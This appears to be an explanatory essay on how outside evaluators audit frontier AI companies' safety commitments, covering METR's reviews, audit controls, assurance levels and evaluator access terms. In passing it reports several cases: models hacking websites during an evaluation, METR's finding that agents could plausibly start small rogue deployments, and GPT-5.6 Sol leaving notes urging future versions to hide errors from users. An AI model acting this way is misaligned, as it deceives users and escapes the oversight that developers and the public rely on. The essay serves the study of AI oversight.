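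Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, rejects the same step in Anthropic's August 2026 report, which lists eight similar pathways. He argues that a company's answers to the dangers it has thought of are weak evidence of how it would handle one it hasn't. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He notes that in one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI later prompted it to review its records. In 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, so that its statements that it had found none would be more convincing.

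Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not done so when the report came out. METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report.

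An evaluator can also build its own case from scratch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

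METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, the kind of evidence it had criticised in Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their confidential information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Until they approved the use of their information, they could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

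In the assessment, METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against a company's efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become considerably more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

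METR's May assessment sounds more worrying than its March reviews, in which it agreed that a persistent rogue deployment inside Anthropic contributed little to the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6. The two judgements are compatible, because agents might be able to start a small rogue deployment that the company would soon shut down, and the chance of catastrophe could still be very low. The May assessment also covered three other companies and their most capable internal models. But someone who read only the March reviews might not learn that METR thought small rogue deployments were plausible, because Anthropic's reports addressed a different question.

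METR now thinks that, for misalignment, regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, so a check at release can come too late or not happen. Reviews of a company's argument are still useful, because the company has to set out its reasoning in enough detail for someone to find any mistakes.

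### If a company tried to game the review

Independent assessments and reviews both depend on information from the company. When METR published its 2025 review, it said it had assumed that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith. It also warned that its own practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

METR asked a good question about training pressure, and Anthropic looked into it and reported that its first answer might have been wrong. A dishonest company could have repeated the first answer and supplied a few documents that seemed to support it. METR probably would not have found out, because it had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers.

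## How would an outsider audit compliance with a whole policy?

Each of METR's reviews examined an argument about risk, but a safety framework also contains many promises about how a company will behave. In its 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic promised to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, to let staff report possible breaches to that officer anonymously, and to develop procedures for safety incidents. An outsider could confirm with a phone call that the company has such an officer, but would find it much harder to learn whether staff trust the reporting channel enough to use it.

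Homewood and colleagues divide the planning of a compliance review into six choices, and describe versions of each that range from minimalist to comprehensive.

| Choice | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several technical fields |
| Information sources | Documents on how the company is organised | Those documents, internal records, staff interviews, and access to models and technical systems |
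| Method of assessment | Grade the company against the framework's own wording | Turn the framework into a detailed set of controls and test them |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish a summary, and share more detail in confidence with governments, industry bodies and large customers |
| Response to non-compliance | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
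| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

They also describe an intermediate version, and think a leading company could manage either that or the minimalist one for its first review. The minimalist version would be cheap and give the company some practice. But the company could keep the result to itself, so outsiders might learn only that an accounting firm had read some documents.

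### Who reviews, and what they see

Homewood and colleagues compare six types of firm on five qualities. They rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for managing risk, reviewing compliance, public reputation and handling sensitive information, but low for AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR have that expertise but had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper came out, so a joint team would cover both gaps.

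Joint teams have their own problems. If a company hires two firms separately, its staff may not know which firm needs what, and each firm can blame the other for a problem that both missed. Accounting firms often hire specialists as subcontractors, which leaves one firm responsible for the whole review. But the lead firm may weaken a technical finding it doesn't understand, so the specialists should be able to put their own conclusions in the report.

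Homewood and colleagues divide the information a reviewer might use into structural, procedural, operational and technical groups. Suppose a company has promised that its safety officer will approve every release. An organisation chart (structural) shows that this officer exists. The release instructions (procedural) show that approval is a required step. Interviews (operational) may reveal that engineers skip the step when they are in a hurry. System logs (technical) show whether approval came before or after the release. Each successive group gives the reviewer better evidence but takes more staff time and exposes more confidential information.

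An outsider can turn this evidence into a verdict in three ways. The one that takes the least work is to grade each promise as written, which works badly if the promise is vague. Another is to break each promise into controls, meaning policies, processes or technical measures that change a risk, and test those. The third is to grade how mature each of the company's processes is. If a company promises to forecast when its models will reach a threshold, for example, the lowest of five levels means it does little or no forecasting, and the third means it forecasts consistently and uses the results in its decisions. Homewood and colleagues think maturity grades probably go further than a compliance review needs. They prefer controls, though these take time to write and can become too rigid when risks change.

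Timing also affects the result. A company that can choose the date may wait until its records look good, and a fixed date gives staff a reason to follow the policy more carefully in the few weeks before the review. Reviews can also follow events such as a planned release or a serious incident, but a company that rarely has such events may go a long time without a review. A yearly review seems a reasonable minimum, though it would have been awkward at Anthropic in 2026, when the policy changed so often that the reviewer would have had to apply different rules to different months.

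The six choices also limit one another. If the reviewer is allowed to read only public documents and organisation charts, a technical specialist has little to do and nobody can test a detailed set of controls. A company that advertises an expert team should also disclose what it let the team see.

### Turning one promise into tests

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained" as one of their aims. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but this promise is still a useful example because most people would agree on what counts as theft.

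An auditor can't test that sentence directly. A careful thief leaves no trace, so an absence of known thefts proves little, and the sentence does not specify which thieves the company expects to stop. The auditor needs controls to test, which the company ought to have in place before the period under review. The controls below and the limits in them are invented.

| Control | Evidence | Test | What counts as failure |
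|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps a list of every copy of the weights | The list, storage records and cloud bills | Search the company's storage for files that could be weights, and compare them with the list | Any copy missing from the list |
| Staff lose access within one working day of leaving or changing jobs | Access permissions and personnel records | Compare the two for everyone who had access during the year | Anyone who kept access for longer |
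| Nobody can open the weights without a second person's approval | Access logs and approval requests | Match every access to an earlier approval, and try to open the weights with one account | An access without approval, or a successful attempt |
| The network blocks large transfers from the machines that hold the weights | Network settings and a history of changes to them | Try to send out a dummy file of the same size, whole and then in small pieces over several days | Enough data leaves to rebuild the file |
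| Security staff investigate unusual access within an hour | Alerts and records of the response | Set off alerts without warning, including at night | Any alert that waits more than an hour |

A small random sample of access records can reveal widespread carelessness but will almost certainly miss a single theft. Suppose staff opened the weights 5,000 times in a year and skipped the second approval 5% of the time. A random sample of 60 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one of these cases. That chance falls to about 45% if staff skipped approval 1% of the time, and to just over 1% if one employee skipped it once to steal a copy. Accesses and approvals are both computer records, so the auditor should use a program to compare all 5,000. The auditor should also open the weights a few times under supervision and check that each access appears in the log, because the comparison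 can't detect accesses that were never logged.

### A control that works all year

A control can exist on paper and work on the day of an audit even if it didn't work for parts of the year. For example, the company might adopt the two-person rule on 1 January but not have the software that enforces it ready until 1 March. In July, engineers might switch the software off for three weeks to finish an urgent training run. An auditor who visits in December could see the software working and miss both gaps.

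An auditor needs records for the whole year to find the periods when the rule against opening the weights alone was not in force. Reading the rule or trying to open the weights alone on the day of the audit would not reveal them. The auditor could usefully report the dates of those periods, that staff opened the weights about 1,100 times during them, and that there was no sign of theft. That is a clear breach of the control, though it doesn't show that anyone stole anything.

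Auditors check two things, which they call design and operating effectiveness. The White House Accord's requirement that controls be "operating as intended" concerns the second. Homewood and colleagues' sample scoring sheet includes a quarterly review of threats, with a "Yes / No" box for whether the company has implemented it. A better sheet would have room for the dates of all four reviews, since a company that held one in January and no others could otherwise tick "Yes".

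A control may also work in one place but not in another. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. An auditor who tested the filters only on the public service could have found them working. Whether the chats broke a commitment depends on whether that commitment covered contractors. An auditor should therefore settle in writing which users and systems a control applies to before testing it.

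Some failures matter more than others. If a former employee's account stayed open for nine days and nobody used it, the company failed the control but probably came to no harm. Switching off the two-person rule for three weeks is much more serious. The company and the auditor should agree beforehand how to grade failures, because afterwards the company will have an interest in calling each one minor.

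All five controls could work throughout the year and still leave attackers a way in. The servers that run a model have to load its weights automatically, without two people's approval, so an attacker who took over one of those servers might never encounter the two-person rule. An accountant could perform every test in the table correctly and miss this, which is a good reason to have a security specialist on the team.

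### What security certificates cover

AI companies already pay outsiders to check their security. According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic is certified to ISO 27001 and OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. Both companies have web pages called trust centres. AI developers typically disclose ISO and SOC 2 certifications on such pages, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

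ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there and chooses controls to address them. An outside certification body then checks that the company runs this system and meets the standard's requirements, with shorter checks each year and a full one every three years. The certificate is good evidence that someone at the company manages security in an organised way, but not that a skilled attacker would fail.

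A SOC 2 report is closer to the worked example. An accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the exceptions the auditor found. It could reveal that engineers had switched off the two-person rule in July, but only if the auditor tested that control.

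Technology companies commonly advertise their security certificates but share the audit reports only under non-disclosure agreements, so the public usually can't find out whether an audit covered the model weights or what exceptions the auditor listed. A company could publish both facts without helping an attacker much, and they would be more useful to outsiders than another certificate.

A certificate can also cover less than its description suggests. In its *voluntary commitments*, Anthropic describes outside certification as "independent validation of our risk frameworks" and says it has achieved ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. That standard concerns how an organisation governs its AI work in general, so a company could meet it and still break a particular promise in its own scaling policy.

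### Attackers, hired and real

Penetration testers try to break in, with the company's permission. In the weights example, the company could protect a dummy file exactly as it protects the real weights and ask the testers to steal it. According to Brundage and colleagues, good testers show the route they took, rank the weaknesses by severity and recommend repairs, often over several rounds. Such testing can expose problems that a checklist misses, such as the unguarded route through a server.

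It can also correct a badly chosen audit boundary. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training computers or research tools more exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, so an audit of the public service alone could be badly misleading.

A successful break-in is strong evidence that the defences are too weak for an attacker of similar skill, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that they are strong enough. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a real state attacker may succeed even where a realistic simulation has failed. Hired testers have a deadline, a budget and a contract that limits what they may do, while a foreign intelligence service can spend years on one target, bribe or threaten an employee, tamper with a supplier's equipment, and stockpile software flaws that nobody else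 knows about.

An audit therefore needs to specify which attackers the company is supposed to stop. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). A company at each of its five security levels could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who look for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
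4. routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations;
5. the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

The scale describes attackers, so two companies that both have an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report can be at different levels. Neither document shows that a company could resist a determined state. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, doubted that Anthropic could reach that level of security soon without something close to a pause, so it would be odd to treat an ordinary certificate as evidence that it had.

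Companies with certificates still have lapses. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributes two incidents involving its models partly to "a failure of operational security". It says it has since improved its containment and monitoring, and that it plans an independent review with METR.

### Checks between visits

An outside auditor who comes once a year will find the July gap several months late, while an internal audit team could find it in July. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as a team that checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. The team is supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades.

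Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three layers. Checks on a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round its safeguards. Checks on the surrounding systems, including those that protect the weights, last longer, and checks on decision-making authority last longest. An internal team could therefore test the two-person rule every month and review the board's role in approving releases perhaps once a year.

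A company can staff its internal audit team entirely with employees, appoint its own chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists, or hire an outside firm for the whole job. Employees pose less of a security risk than visitors, but they depend on the company for their salaries and often hold shares that may rise in value with the next launch. In a company run by its founders, an internal auditor may also find it hard to tell the board that a founder has ignored the policy.

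An outside auditor should use the internal team's work but verify it. Homewood and colleagues suggest that an internal review beforehand can reduce the cost of the outside one, because the company can find and fix problems first. That is useful as long as the company keeps a record of what it fixed. If the auditor saw only the corrected version, the report would understate the problems the company had that year. The auditor can repeat some of the internal tests, choosing which ones without notice, and accept the rest if the results match.

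### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system, with some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | Feasible already |
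| AAL-2 | Several months | One or more systems, internal records and interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
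| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of that, plus computer hardware and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

In the weights example, an AAL-1 auditor might accept a written statement that the two-person rule was in force. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the statement with logs and interviews, and would probably find the July gap if the sample included that system. An AAL-3 auditor would have seen in July that the software was off. An AAL-4 auditor would also consider whether someone had altered the logs, and would want records that nobody could change without leaving a trace.

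Higher levels also make it harder for a company to show the auditor only favorable evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company has many versions of its models, including research models and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. At AAL-1, an auditor may reach a correct conclusion about one version that provides little information about the others. At AAL-2, the auditor would also check that the model examined was the one customers were using.

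Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for companies whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the frontier. They suggest that agreements between countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, may eventually need AAL-4, which they compare to the verification of arms control treaties.

They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the levels above several million dollars a year, though they describe these estimates as very uncertain. Even the highest figure is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue. For the largest companies, the main obstacles are a shortage of qualified auditors, the sensitivity of what auditors would see, and, at the top levels, the need for technology that doesn't exist yet.

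An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively lying. Anthropic's known lapses, such as its late round of tests and its doubtful first answer to METR about training, have mostly looked like carelessness, and an AAL-2 audit should find many problems of that sort. But the assumption may seem naive when so much money is at stake, and an AAL-2 audit would be a poor basis for trusting a company that wanted to hide a training run. A government or rival worried about that would need at least AAL-3.

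### Has anyone published such an audit?

No leading AI company appears to have published a full outside review of its compliance with its own safety framework. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks covered compliance with these frameworks. Homewood and colleagues name two companies that had promised to commission such reviews: Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. The closest public equivalent is still Anthropic's own list of its lapses from 2024. METR's published reviews go deeper than that list, but they cover the evidence and reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports, not its compliance with the whole policy.

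Accenture's work for Anthropic could eventually fill part of this gap. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which the companies announced on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it will include evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, enough for up to 200 AAL-2 audits annually at the lowest cost estimate.

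That list, which may be incomplete, includes ways to examine models and their safeguards but no way to check whether Anthropic followed its policy. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators in general can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, and that they will be able to follow decisions and speak directly to employees. It also said in September that many details were still unsettled.

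Homewood and colleagues rate consulting firms low on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews, so Accenture is a slightly surprising choice by their standards. Faculty should supply much of the AI expertise, but if Anthropic wanted Accenture to do a compliance review, someone would still have to supply the experience. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* that Anthropic is paying for the work directly, which raises a separate question about independence.

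The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture may therefore in time be able to compare how different companies carry out similar promises. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio. Anthropic said then that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and rights to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. To audit even the five controls in the worked example, Accenture would need a year of access logs, personnel records and permission to test the network.

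## How much can evaluators see, and what may they publish?

The logs and personnel records that Accenture would need belong to Anthropic, and an outsider sees such material only if the company agrees. The company usually also has a say in what the outsider publishes. For example, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary before it came out. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators much more access, on terms that vary by company and evaluator.

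### Kinds of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, which can make their findings less reliable. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes three levels of access, from black-box, where evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, to white-box, where they can also examine the model's internal workings.

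Evaluators need more than access to a model to check a scaling commitment, because many of the facts are in the company's records or known to its employees. Each row of this table adds a kind of access to the row above and gives one claim that an evaluator could not check without it.

| Access | A claim the evaluator can now check |
|---|---|
| The public model | The product refuses to help with a biological weapon |
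| A private version without safeguards, with its chain of thought | The model lacks the ability, and isn't just refusing |
| Checkpoints, the copies a company saves during training | The copy that staff were using two months before release was also below the threshold |
| Training records, such as data, rewards and transcripts | Training did not reward the model for hiding its reasoning |
| Unredacted internal documents | Managers had seen the worst test result when they approved the release |
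| Private staff interviews | Engineers followed the written procedure even when they were in a hurry |
| Employee-like access | No team had a worse result that the company left out of its report |

Companies can grant these kinds of access in any order. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR had unredacted documents and interviewed an employee, but it didn't have the training records. With those, it might have found the pressure on the model's written reasoning without having to ask.

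Unlike the other kinds of access, employee-like access lets evaluators find information they didn't know to ask for. With an ordinary staff account, they can search internal documents, follow links between them, and come across a test that nobody had mentioned.

White-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, helps evaluators test models that recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need it because a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Evaluators with this access can check the internals for signs of recognition. They can also use "steering", which means changing the model's internal activity during a test, to see whether it behaves worse when it no longer treats the situation as artificial. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from wider access, but METR ran into the same problem when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence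 on Claude Opus 4.6.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

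Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord later that month, but it doesn't specify how much access to allow, so a company could hire an outside auditor under it and still allow far less than Amodei and Altman offered. Google and Meta had already given some access by taking part in METR's assessment of February and March 2026, but xAI did not take part. All three may have arranged more access since then without announcing it.

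### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic then became more open in them. The company is developing three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
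|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

Six METR employees are in the third tier. They have Anthropic laptops, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say what kind of information was redacted and whether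 it agrees with the redaction.

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, which is the design of the network. Companies often have lawyers investigate serious incidents, which can make the findings privileged, so METR might lose access to the records it most wants. Anthropic could reduce that risk by telling METR how many documents it has withheld as privileged and what each one concerns.

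SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. It has published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after this review. Some biological details should stay secret, but a right to redact them would protect them just as well as a right to approve the whole review, and would leave Anthropic less able to suppress criticism.

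Evaluators' right to challenge redactions in public makes the reports they don't challenge more credible. Suppose a company removes a serious finding from three of ten reports. If the evaluators can object openly, readers know which three to doubt. Otherwise all ten look equally good, and readers have to trust each of them a little less.

### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI tried a short version of embedded evaluation before either pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and used OpenAI devices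 that never left the building.

METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to make redactions and used it, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it currently uses, but they had not verified the fixes. A contract for this kind of work could easily let the evaluators return to check the fixes.

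The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the researchers finished. In the meantime, OpenAI had announced that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The evaluators could see a lot, which presumably made OpenAI safer, but in September the public had no published assessment of how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. The assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI is training models or using them internally. Depending on the task, evaluators can get checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the engineers responsible. These cover most rows in the access table, but each evaluator gets only some of them.

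| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Code, training data, results of training runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, and checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run, for now |
| Transluce | Models, safety documents and pre-approved researchers | No wider access |
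| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. There is reason to ask, since OpenAI itself reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Each claim requires evidence that an outsider with only the public model could not get. For example, Apollo needs the reward records to assess the claim about training, and OpenAI's records of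 internal use to assess the claim about past attempts.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The largest run is a sensible choice if a company has to pick one, but METR won't learn much about problems that arose in a smaller one.

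Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether the company is keeping its commitments.

Several critics object that none of this amounts to what Altman promised. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners, but notes that it presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI should not have the final say over so much of an investigation into itself, or set different terms for each evaluator. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.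 Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* says the evaluators also have no access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for messaging. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

OpenAI is right about the standards, but Altman set one in his pledge. Anthropic has come close to meeting it with one evaluator, with some exclusions. OpenAI has not yet done so with any evaluator.

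### What METR and Apollo ask for

The day before Anthropic announced its tiers, METR published its own proposals. It wants companies to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have the same access to code and computing systems as an employee studying the same question, including the model's training code. Anthropic's third tier meets much of this. OpenAI's summer pilot fell short of METR's proposals on openness about redactions, and its November agreement with METR gives less access than METR wanted.

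SecureBio has published principles too, which it applies to every assessment. SecureBio based them on the AEF-1 standard.

Apollo accepted more limits at OpenAI than METR did at Anthropic, and described them unusually clearly. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not withhold information or ask for its removal simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, and will list in each report the questions it couldn't assess.

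Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for formal confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But readers may not learn much unless Apollo can also describe what it asked about.

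There is a fair reason for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or bear a grudge. But it also lets OpenAI keep true but undocumented facts out of the report, and it creates a risk for the engineer. If only four people knew about that weekend, OpenAI would learn from a request to confirm it that one of them had talked. Apollo could make this less likely by asking for confirmation of many statements at once, including some it had already established from records.

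### Whether staff feel free to talk

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Pravda.ru reports that an evaluator who wants a serious conversation with anyone else has to involve management first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that evaluators discover their blind spots through unrestricted interviews. An employee who thinks a manager ignored a bad result is also unlikely to tell an evaluator if that requires management's permission.

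The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers has probably made staff even more cautious. In September 2026 the company's security team called in Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and dismissed all three about a week later.

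OpenAI says the people it dismissed had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to the outside researcher. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this, but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The three deny ever sharing confidential information with outsiders, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. According to Balesni, the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the press. Balesni had sent him a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he had removed company secrets from it and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt because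 OpenAI had assigned Korbak to help METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Wang says the company gave her a different reason, which was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email using access she had asked it to remove nearly a year earlier. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, its other employees have seen a colleague lose a job that included working with outside evaluators after messaging one of them. Korbak and Balesni both say former colleagues are now afraid. Both are parties to the dispute and are reporting what others told them, but fear would be a natural reaction.

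Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals. Anthropic gave its staff such a rule when it told them to treat METR's people like colleagues except on a few listed subjects. OpenAI's list of approved employees is also clear and may reassure the people on it, but it doesn't help an employee who isn't on the list and has something to report.

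### Leaks, security and cost

Companies have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. They worry that an evaluator's staff could take secrets to rivals, and METR works with several competing companies at once. Its researchers also change jobs, and Greenblatt joined it from Redwood.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that new staff get one-to-one training on confidentiality. METR's policy also lists easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, holding confidential discussions in a room with thin walls, and betting on prediction markets about subjects where METR may have inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something can reveal information. This makes it harder for evaluators to be open about the limits of their access, so the contract should settle in advance what they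 may disclose about those limits.

Good security habits don't remove the risk of a breach. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator with secrets from several leading companies would be an attractive target, and may have fewer security staff than any of them.

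The precautions in OpenAI's pilot deal with part of this problem, because an evaluator who works under supervision on a company device can't easily take the model's weights or a lot of code. Ideas are harder to contain, because a person may be able to explain a new design to a rival in a few sentences. Companies therefore have a stronger case for withholding a model's architecture from evaluators than for withholding test results or transcripts.

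But architecture can also affect safety. The dismissed researchers had warned against new designs that would let models reason for longer without writing down as many of the steps. If a model had such a design, every test that relied on reading its chain of thought would be less informative. An evaluator that can't see the architecture could ask the company for a signed statement on whether the model has such a design. The evaluator could also test how well the model does hard tasks without writing anything down, and would learn a good deal from this without seeing the design.

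Cost is the weakest of the three reasons. The 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* notes that METR's early work with Anthropic needed engineering support from the company. Anthropic can now easily afford that, although the engineers who could best help an evaluator may also be the busiest before a launch.

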